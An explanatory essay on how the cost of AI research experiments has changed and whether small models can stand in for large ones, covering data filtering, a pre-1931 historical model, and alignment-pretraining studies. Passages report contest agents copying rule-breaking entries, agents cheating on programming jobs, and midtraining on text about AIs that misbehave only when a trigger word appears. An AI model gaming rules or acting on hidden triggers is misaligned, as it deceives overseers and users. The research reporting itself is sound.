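Neural architecture search uses a program to design a network, which used to mean training thousands of candidates separately. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham and colleagues (2018) let the candidates share one set of parameters. Their search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, while an earlier search took three to four days on 450 GPUs. It found a slightly less accurate network than the earlier search did. The lower cost didn't make the method important, and Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy calling the old form of architecture search "totally useless by comparison" with AI agents that write and test their own code.

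Yearly rates are misleading for both of these cases because each was a single jump, and there is no reason to expect another fifty-fold improvement the following year. The cases that span five years or more all show improvements of between 2- and 2.5-fold a year.

### When somebody else has already paid

The image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 A100-hours to train in 2022. Two years later, *Stretching Each Dollar* reported that Sehwag and colleagues had trained a comparable model from scratch for $1,890. By their count this was 118 times cheaper, which implies about $223,000 for the original. Most of the saving came from hiding about three-quarters of each image during most of the training, which left the model less to process. But part of their training set was images made by other generators, and they used finished components from other projects to compress the images and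 interpret the captions. The $1,890 does not include the cost of producing those images or components.

Cheap versions of DeepSeek-R1 depend on much larger earlier spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek trained it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the cost of this training stage at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the model R1 was built on.

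Within weeks, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, *s1*, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $21 at $3 per GPU-hour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model. On a hard mathematics competition, *s1* solved 57 percent of the problems and R1 solved 80 percent. The $21 does not include the cost of training Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. With that many tokens and 32.5 billion parameters, the usual formula gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $7.4 million at 40 percent utilisation.

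TinyZero, a project led by the Berkeley student Jiayi Pan, came closer to repeating the procedure. It used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to solve a simple number puzzle, and the model checked and corrected its own attempts along the way. The project cost less than $30. It used no teacher model, but it too started from one of Alibaba's pretrained models.

This dependence is not a problem for studies of reinforcement learning itself, because they can start from a downloaded model. But R1's cheap successors have not made it cheaper to study what pretraining contributes.

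Even the GPT-2 case also relies on an earlier, much larger training run that its cost doesn't include. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those grades to sort the rest. Training Llama 3 70B took thousands of times as much compute as training GPT-2.

### Experiments that stayed expensive

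GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table of the largest known training runs. At 40 percent utilisation, that would take 15 million H100-hours and cost $44 million at $3 an hour. Estimates of the original cost start at about $40 million, counting only energy and wear on the chips, and are roughly twice as high at cloud prices. The cost of repeating the training run has therefore halved at best. No outsider could repeat it faithfully, because OpenAI's technical report leaves out the model's size, training data and methods.

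Matching GPT-4's scores has become much cheaper, but only companies have done it. DeepSeek's base model for R1 was broadly as good as the original GPT-4 on standard tests. By 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came within about a point of GPT-4 on a common test of general knowledge. Its training took roughly 210,000 H100-hours, which would cost $630,000, or one-seventieth of today's price of repeating GPT-4. That is still far beyond an ordinary group's budget, and OpenAI hasn't published the training data or the full recipe.

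The largest training runs have meanwhile grown. The same table puts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times GPT-4's compute. Renting chips for that run would cost nearly $1 billion.

The large game-playing systems show a different obstacle. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a five-on-five video game. Berner and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that training its network over ten months took 770 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. A second version, which they trained from scratch with the final settings, used about a fifth of the compute and won 98 percent of its games against the first. At today's prices, that much compute would cost about $27,000 on H100s, which a well-funded group could afford.

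Yet no outside group appears to have published a Dota system of that strength. The $27,000 covers only the chips that updated the network. OpenAI also had to run the games, which in 2018 took 128,000 ordinary processor cores. At an assumed one cent per core-hour, using that many cores for two months would cost about $1.8 million. AI chips have become much better value since then, but they can't run the game. The game's developer has also changed it many times, so a new team would be training on a different version.

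DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of human players at StarCraft II in 2019. In 2020, the developers of StarCraft Commander reported that their system had beaten top professional players with about a tenth of AlphaStar's compute. Like AlphaStar's developers, they worked at a company with a large cluster.

AlphaZero was as expensive as these systems, but volunteers rebuilt it within about a year. A Go position takes almost no computation to simulate, the rules never change, and DeepMind had described the method in detail. Many enthusiasts also donated computing time on their own machines.

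### Why the famous cases flatter the trend

When an experiment becomes cheap, people write about it because the low price is news. Gwern's reading list includes ImageNet for $25, CIFAR-10 for $0.26, BERT for $20 and GPT-2 for $672, all with the price in the title. It has no title about a replication that ran out of money. METR notes the same bias in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model of GPT-2's design as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest's public history contains only ideas that worked.

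One hobbyist trained *nanochat d24 base champion* on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The model reached about 59 percent of GPT-2's CORE score, and its page openly reports that it failed to match GPT-2. Such reports are rare, and nobody knows how many similar attempts went unreported, so there is no way to calculate the average fall in cost across all attempts.

Popular benchmarks also get far more attention than an ordinary experiment could. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In a second study, from July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent speedup takes around 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400. At that rate, the labour for the whole speedup would have cost over $800,000, though the early steps were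 probably easier because most borrowed known techniques. At $3 per GPU-hour, the speedup reduced the price of a run from $18 to about 60 cents, so no research group would pay for that work to save money on its own experiment.

AI agents now do some of this work, but it still isn't cheap. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents run about 10,000 experiments to cut one speedrun record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. This 2 percent gain took 14,000 H200-hours, which even at $3 an hour comes to $42,000, almost exactly what OpenAI's original GPT-2 run cost. For another small-model contest, the cloud company Runpod sponsored $1 million of compute. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes how some high-scoring entries in that contest broke the rules and other contestants' agents copied them. This is another reason to distrust the best scores on a crowded leaderboard.

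The gains may also be specific to the contest. Gundlach reports that the speedrun's founder, Keller Jordan, thinks some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. But the Muon optimiser came out of the speedrun and large models such as Kimi K2 now use it, so a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* is too dismissive in comparing the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow a common bacterium. Other experiments can reuse general improvements like Muon, but not a learning rate tuned over hundreds of runs for one model on one dataset.

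The cost of training GPT-2 also fell so far partly because the original run was inefficient. Byrnes guesses that engineering work alone can make a hasty first version 20 times cheaper, but that only about a 3-fold saving remains once the easy gains are gone. OpenAI trained GPT-2 before anyone knew the best balance of parameters and data, and its hardware ran at low utilisation. A group starting today from nanochat's code already has those savings, so its costs are unlikely to fall another 600-fold by 2033.

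AI agents could eventually bring this kind of tuning to experiments that few people work on. METR gave several models the speedrun record of March 2026 and let them try to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, and the best run was worth up to about $3,000 of human effort. In June 2026 an automated system from the startup Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61*. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the company says the system proposes each change, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one.

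## Whether a small experiment can stand in for a large one

Training a model that matches GPT-2's test scores now costs less than $100, but such experiments are worth running only if their results also hold for much larger models. Findings about how models learn usually do, if researchers tune the small models carefully, but findings about training data are less dependable. Small models mostly can't be used to study the behaviour of capable agents, because they can't do the tasks involved.

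### What it costs to keep pace with the frontier

Epoch AI currently estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5-fold a year and training costs grow about 3.5-fold. Its earlier estimate, which went back to 2016, put cost growth at 2.4-fold a year.

Suppose a research group always wants to train at 1 percent of frontier compute. Its compute has to grow 5-fold a year, while each dollar buys 1.49 times as much:

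yearly rise in cost = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

The cost of the experiment therefore rises about 3.4-fold every year. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the 5-fold rate is 4 to 6, which puts the yearly rise in cost between 2.7- and 4-fold. Better algorithms don't lower this cost, because the group has fixed its share of compute, not the result it wants to reach.

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies publish few such figures, so there may be larger runs. The next table starts from Grok 4 and assumes $3 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation.

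| Years from now | 1 percent of the frontier (FLOP) | Cost of that run | Share of the frontier that $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $10.5 million | 1/105,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $35 million | 1/350,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | $119 million | 1/1.2 million |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁶ | $398 million | 1/4 million |

No university group can afford even the experiment in the table's first row. Renters have recently done worse than the table implies, because H100 rental prices rose 57 percent in the year to November 2026 instead of falling. If frontier training runs grew at their usual rate that year, renting the compute for an experiment 1 percent as large came to cost nearly eight times as much.

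Growth in frontier training compute may slow. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks an end to that trend could slow growth after 2027. Epoch AI also points out that the leading companies may come to own so much of the world's compute that their own compute can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If frontier training compute grew at that rate, an experiment using 1 percent of it would still become about 1.7 times as expensive each year. Spending shows little sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, though these totals cover more than training.

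### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, including for the richest developers.

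They illustrate this with three groups: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and academics or hobbyists. As efficiency improves, large investors are the first to train a model with a new ability. The moderate spenders follow, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investors have moved on to abilities that nobody else can reach. If they also raise their spending, as they have been doing, the gap widens.

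Pilz and colleagues' argument is a conceptual model, and they drew its curves by hand instead of fitting them to data. They also assume at first that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice, the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and some improvements save more compute in larger runs, so small groups probably gain less than they would in the model.

Small budgets can catch up with large ones where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them by almost nothing. Researchers studying an ability of this kind don't have to keep up with the most advanced models, but those who need to study the newest models do, unless a small model can stand in for them.

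### Evidence that small runs are enough

AI companies already rely heavily on experiments smaller than their final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research. But an experiment that is small for a company may be enormous by academic standards. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its roughly $5 billion budget on everything except the final runs.

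The main theoretical support for using small experiments in place of large ones comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. If the same formula holds from tiny models to huge ones, a researcher can compare two designs cheaply in small models and extrapolate to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that poor tuning led many researchers to conclude that the laws break down below about 100 million parameters.

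One study fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. The law predicted the larger model's performance accurately only with 256 combinations. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9 percent came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

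The search is practical because small runs use little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

Scaling laws are less reliable when extrapolated to much larger models. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates, each from 128 small runs. The estimates agreed well near the sizes tested but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because small runs provide little information about the lowest loss a model could reach. An accurate forecast for a model eight times larger is therefore weak evidence that a forecast for one a thousand times larger will be accurate.

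Researchers can also reuse hyperparameters from small models in large ones. The best-known method is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. A wider model uses more numbers in each calculation, so the same learning rate changes its output more at every step. To compensate, µP lowers the learning rate of the main layers in inverse proportion to width and adjusts the random starting values. A researcher who tunes a model 128 units wide and then builds one 1,024 units wide divides that learning rate by eight.

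*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts the original tests, in which settings found on a 40-million-parameter model worked for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7 percent as much as pretraining the large model. At that ratio, a group planning a $10,000 run could tune it for $700. A full-size sweep can cost as much as the run itself. The developers of the video model *Summer-22B* (2026) also found that learning rates tuned at 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at 1 billion.

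But width is only one of the things that change as a model grows. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer runs need lower peak learning rates even with µP. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings carried over well to wider image classifiers but not to a much deeper one. The theory behind µP is also incomplete, since *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that µP works well even when the theory's assumptions fail. And good settings only ensure that a large run goes smoothly, so a researcher can't use them to predict its results.

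### How often small models pick the right data

*DataDecide* is the most direct test of whether small experiments lead to the right decision. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Those models used roughly 2 percent of the compute of the large run.

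None of the eight scaling-law methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried led to better decisions for the same compute. The choice of benchmark mattered much more. Results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, could be predicted from small models with a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the large model's own training was well under way.

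How performance is measured can matter as much as which benchmark is used. On two programming tests, the small models solved so few problems that their accuracy had almost no predictive value. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, they could pick the better collection of training data about 80 percent of the time. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models are therefore partly visible in small ones. On two mathematics tests, however, the small models' results still didn't predict the large model's accuracy, even with this measure.

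Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that tests like *DataDecide* train on every collection with the same settings. Different data need different settings, and a company would tune its large model for the data it chose. In one comparison, a slightly higher learning rate reversed which of two collections looked better.

Researchers ranked 23 data recipes using models with 70 million to 125 million parameters, then compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 when they trained the small models at learning rates far below the usual value. The low rate produces worse models, but their rankings seem to reflect how well the data match the test text, without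 the complications that larger steps introduce.

This fix costs little, but the proof behind it covers only a much simpler kind of model. The largest models in both studies also had only about 1 billion parameters, so neither study shows that researchers can use small models to choose data for frontier models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) covers larger models, using 1-billion-parameter models to predict the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion. It scores each small model by how well that model predicts a stronger model's written solutions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains that researchers need substitute measures like this because small models often score near chance on benchmarks and their loss on general text is a poor guide to later performance.

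### Evidence that small runs mislead

Wang and colleagues tested only training runs that used each text once. When good text is scarce, developers repeat it, and the best number of repetitions can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed 100 million tokens from a specialised collection with general web text. They varied how many times they repeated the specialised text, while keeping it at 80 percent of training.

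On a collection of mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes through the data than with 8. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes were better. At 520 million, the loss was 0.52 nats lower with 8 passes than with 16, which means the model trained with 16 passes gave the correct next token about 40 percent less probability on average. A second experiment with new random seeds found almost the same difference. A researcher who used the smallest model to choose the number of passes would have trained the largest one for twice as many passes and got a worse result.

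Wang and Kanamori describe the reversal with a simple formula, in which r is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants:

loss = A + B ÷ √r + P × N × r

The middle term is the benefit of more training, which shrinks with each pass. The last term is the harm from repetition, which grows with model size. The best r is then proportional to N to the power −2/3, so a model ten times larger should be trained on the special text about 4.6 times less often. The formula predicts the direction of this change better than its size. It gave 4 passes as the best number for the 520-million-parameter model, which did better with 8. Even the direction depends on the set-up, since in another cited study, where training length grew with model size, larger models did best with slightly more repetition.

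Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Scores on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in those of another group, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

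This finding is weaker evidence against small experiments than it seems, because it comes mostly from one set of models and because a score that is hard to extrapolate can still rank two designs correctly. A researcher who only wants to know which of two training datasets is better does not need to predict a score.

Some abilities, though, barely appear in small models, so there is almost nothing to measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that learned from its written solutions, on tests including AIME, a hard mathematics competition, MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, which covers advanced science.

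| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third on AIME. A study of how models solve MATH problems could probably use it, but a study of AIME problems would mostly record failures. These models also had a strong teacher, and a model of the same size trained without one would probably do worse, so the table is a generous estimate of what small models can do.

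Long post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, is another obstacle. Epoch AI argues that distillation alone is unlikely to produce reasoning that works in many settings, which usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A model that has just finished pretraining, however large, won't show effects that appear only after such training. Such training also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, and Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for it.

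### Which questions survive at small scale

Small experiments stand in best for large ones when the question is about how models learn. The answers usually show up in the loss, which changes smoothly with model size, and the mechanism already exists in small models. One example is where to put a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a stable range. The original design applied them after each block of calculations (post-norm), while current practice is to apply them before each block (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle the matter, partly because the difference is clearest in deep models, which are expensive to train.

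In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 runs of models with 4 million to 134 million parameters. Together, the runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, which would cost roughly $1,200 at $250 each. Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower loss for the same compute over the sizes tested, but under one extrapolation post-norm did better at much larger sizes. They chose pre-norm because the fit was most trustworthy near the data, and they already knew which design the field had settled on, a check that a group with a new question would not have.

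A small experiment on the effects of data can often narrow the options, but copying its best setting directly into a large run is risky. Suppose a group has 100 million tokens of medical text and wants to know how many times to repeat them when training a 520-million-parameter model. In Wang and Kanamori's experiment on medical papers, reusing the number of repetitions that worked best for an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats.

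They did better by using the trend in results across 35 million, 50 million and 80 million parameters to shortlist three of the seven pass counts. The shortlist was 4, 8 and 12 passes, and 8 was the best of all seven. The same method also shortlisted the best count for a collection of legal cases. By the usual formula, the small runs and the three shortlisted options for the medical text take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including seven repeats of each option at full size. That would cost around $250 at 40 percent utilisation, although models this small may not reach that level. The experiment is cheap enough to be routine, but it covers only a 15-fold range of sizes.

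Small experiments are least informative about how capable agents behave. A group might ask whether pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI makes an agent less likely to cheat during a long programming job. A 1-billion-parameter model can answer multiple-choice questions about cheating, but it can't do the job, so it never reaches the situations in which a capable agent might cheat. Its answers might not predict what a capable agent would do.

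The experiment needs a model that can finish the work once it has had enough post-training to act as an agent. Qwen2.5-32B, the base for the best distilled model in the table, would cost about $7.4 million to pretrain. Two versions, one with the stories and one without, would cost about $15 million before post-training. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining might reduce the cost to about $740,000 per version. That would work only if the developer had released a checkpoint from that stage and late exposure had the same effect on an agent's behaviour.

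The access effect should make this experiment cheaper over time if the group studies agents as capable as today's. But if it wants to study the agents companies are using when the experiment runs, waiting makes the experiment more expensive, because the group has to keep up with the frontier.

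## Training models from scratch to test a hypothesis

Pretraining two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $15 million, but two versions with 7 billion parameters and far less training text cost about $100,000. A well-funded nonprofit can afford that, and several groups have now run experiments of this size. They change the training data, for example by leaving out a subject or everything written after a certain year, and then test how this affects the model. Each run still costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody has repeated most of these experiments.

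### Why editing a finished model is a weak substitute

Training a finished model to forget a subject is cheaper than training a new model without it. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, compared this approach with leaving text about biological threats out of pretraining. The study tested Circuit Breaking, a leading forgetting method that trains small add-on modules to scramble a model's internal activity whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. On multiple-choice questions, Circuit Breaking suppressed the knowledge better than leaving the text out did.

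They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The models with Circuit Breaking quickly got better at the questions about threats again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles hadn't taught the Circuit Breaking models this knowledge, so it must have been in them all along. A researcher who edits a finished model to see how it behaves without some knowledge is therefore studying a model that still has it.

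Leaving text out of the training data has limits too. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. The models could still reason about facts they hadn't learned in training, so filtering can't make a model incapable of handling a subject.

### Filtering out one subject

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. The strict version of the filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A looser version used a small classifier to select which of these documents to keep.

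Filtering lowered the average score on questions about biological threats from 40 percent to about 30 percent, while scores on general knowledge hardly changed. Guessing gives 25 percent. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original benchmark, so the 30 percent figure comes from versions of the test that remove most such shortcuts.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained each model for less time than commercial developers would, but long enough for the unfiltered model to score 50 percent on the original benchmark. They used the rest of their compute budget to train more filtered versions. A group with a fixed budget has to choose between training a better model and making more comparisons.

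Filtering used less than 1 percent as many FLOP as training one model, but it occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18 percent of the GPU-hours needed for a training run. The keyword search runs on CPUs, which may be why the GPUs performed so few operations in that time. A budget based on FLOP alone would leave out nearly all of the GPU-hours spent on filtering.

### A model of the world before 1931

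No forgetting method could limit a current chatbot to what a reader in 1930 could have known, because nearly all of its training text is more recent. Levine and colleagues therefore trained talkie from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works from before then are in the public domain under US copyright law.

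People who train a model only on text from before a certain date want to know whether it can anticipate later events, arrive at later inventions such as the helicopter, or learn to program from a few examples. They also ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is true only of those trained on web text, since almost every current model learned from web pages or from the output of models that did.

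To measure foresight, they used the model to calculate how surprising each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* was. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But the training data accidentally included some later text, including material about the Second World War, which may have made events of the 1940s look less surprising than they should.

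In the programming test, each model saw example Python functions and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

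The most informative comparison is with a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture and training compute but trained on web pages. talkie did worse on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The remaining gap can't be attributed only to what old text lacks, because talkie's training text was also full of scanning errors.

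Those errors waste a lot of compute. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine scans reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old books.

### What talkie has read by accident

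Modern facts also get into the training data through wrong dates in library catalogues and through introductions and footnotes that later editors add to old books. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model has picked up details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

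Conversation is a poor way to detect whether a model was trained on text about an event. The developers of the model talkie found that it had been trained on text about the Second World War, yet The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, quotes it predicting that there will be no second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away".

Turning talkie into a chatbot brought in more modern influence. Levine and colleagues built the first training examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to grade the model's answers. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. The version from before this stage is better suited to a clean historical experiment.

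Even a perfectly dated collection would not represent everyone alive in 1930. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. A model like this learns from what people printed and libraries kept, so historians can't treat its answers as a survey of opinion at the time.

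### What talkie cost

Levine and colleagues thank Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for money and compute, but don't say what the training cost. The usual formula for training compute gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $43,000 on rented H100s.

This estimate covers only the final pretraining run. Adding the modern twin brings it to about $85,000. Neither figure includes the earlier 7-billion-parameter version, the smaller models in the comparisons, the scanning experiments, the chatbot training, failed runs, or collecting and cleaning the text.

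A real project can also use far more chip time than the formula implies. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training this French model on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 H100-hours over three months, while the formula gives about 68,000. The reported total covers the whole training campaign, so it may include trial runs and restarts as well as slow training. If training talkie exceeded the formula's estimate by the same factor, it cost about $360,000.

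Hobbyists can afford to train smaller historical models. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that trained a 340-million-parameter model on pre-1900 text for about $80 in total. Other projects have released historical models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

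The supply of old text limits this test more than the price of compute does. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion tokens would suit a 50-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $630,000 to train. A cutoff in 1911 would leave less text. Much of the physics Einstein built on was in German, and talkie's collection is almost entirely English.

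A model as capable as the original ChatGPT would almost certainly fail, and researchers would learn little from that about what a stronger one could do. They would probably need to add long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and to write those problems without hinting at later physics. A success would be just as hard to interpret unless they could rule out leaks of later text into the training data. The filter used for talkie let through text about the United Nations, so a similar one could easily miss a physics textbook with the wrong date in its catalogue entry.

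### Stories about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each full run cost about $60,000, and much of the compute came from Isambard, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

Tice and colleagues found that extra training documents about well-behaved AI cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. The model might have memorised the right answers, because the documents were based on the same scenarios as the questions. The researchers therefore also tested it on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. The rate on these fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned something more general.

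The difference also persisted after all versions had gone through the same chatbot training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary version chose the misaligned answer 34 percent of the time and the improved version 9 percent.

The evidence that stories about badly behaved AI do harm is weaker. Adding more of them raised the misaligned rate from 45 to 51 percent on the first set of questions, but didn't raise it on the second. After chatbot training, the version with the extra bad stories was better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat any version with a new random seed, so the 6-point rise might be chance, though a drop of 36 points is very unlikely to be.

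The models were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so these results don't show how an agent would act. O'Brien, who worked on the study, has explained that the team could afford to pretrain only simple models from scratch.

### Adding text is cheap, removing it is not

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good stories only at the end of training. In one version, they trained the ordinary model on just 1 billion more tokens, half of them from such stories. After chatbot training, this model chose the misaligned answer 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on such stories throughout.

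Those last billion tokens are less than 0.2 percent of the training text. If compute is proportional to tokens, training on them would take about 36 H100-hours and cost $110, about 550 times less than a full run. This doesn't include the cost of using several other language models to write the stories.

The shortcut works only for adding text. The version trained without most of the web's writing about AI needed a full pretraining run, as did talkie and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Falling compute prices therefore matter most for experiments that leave text out of the training data.

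Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, has since moved from full pretraining to working mainly on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and chatbot training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Midtraining had given most of the benefit, and it lets the group start from much larger open models. AI companies had also told the group that changes to midtraining would be easier for them to adopt. The group has access to Isambard's roughly 5,000 GH200 chips, which are closely related to the H100, and expects a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

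### What cheaper runs made possible

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses the new approach. Developers sometimes have to train on text that teaches both a useful skill and a bad habit. The study tested whether midtraining could prepare a model to keep the skill without the habit.

The researchers started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. They invented a word and midtrained the model on 300 million tokens about AI systems that misbehave only when this word is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with the word in every prompt, and tested it without the word. If the method worked, the model would connect the bad advice with the word and behave normally without it.

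The special midtraining partly worked. The model gave harmful advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model given the same prompts without that midtraining. Misbehaviour on other kinds of test fell from 41 percent to 17 percent. The model still picked up harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German.

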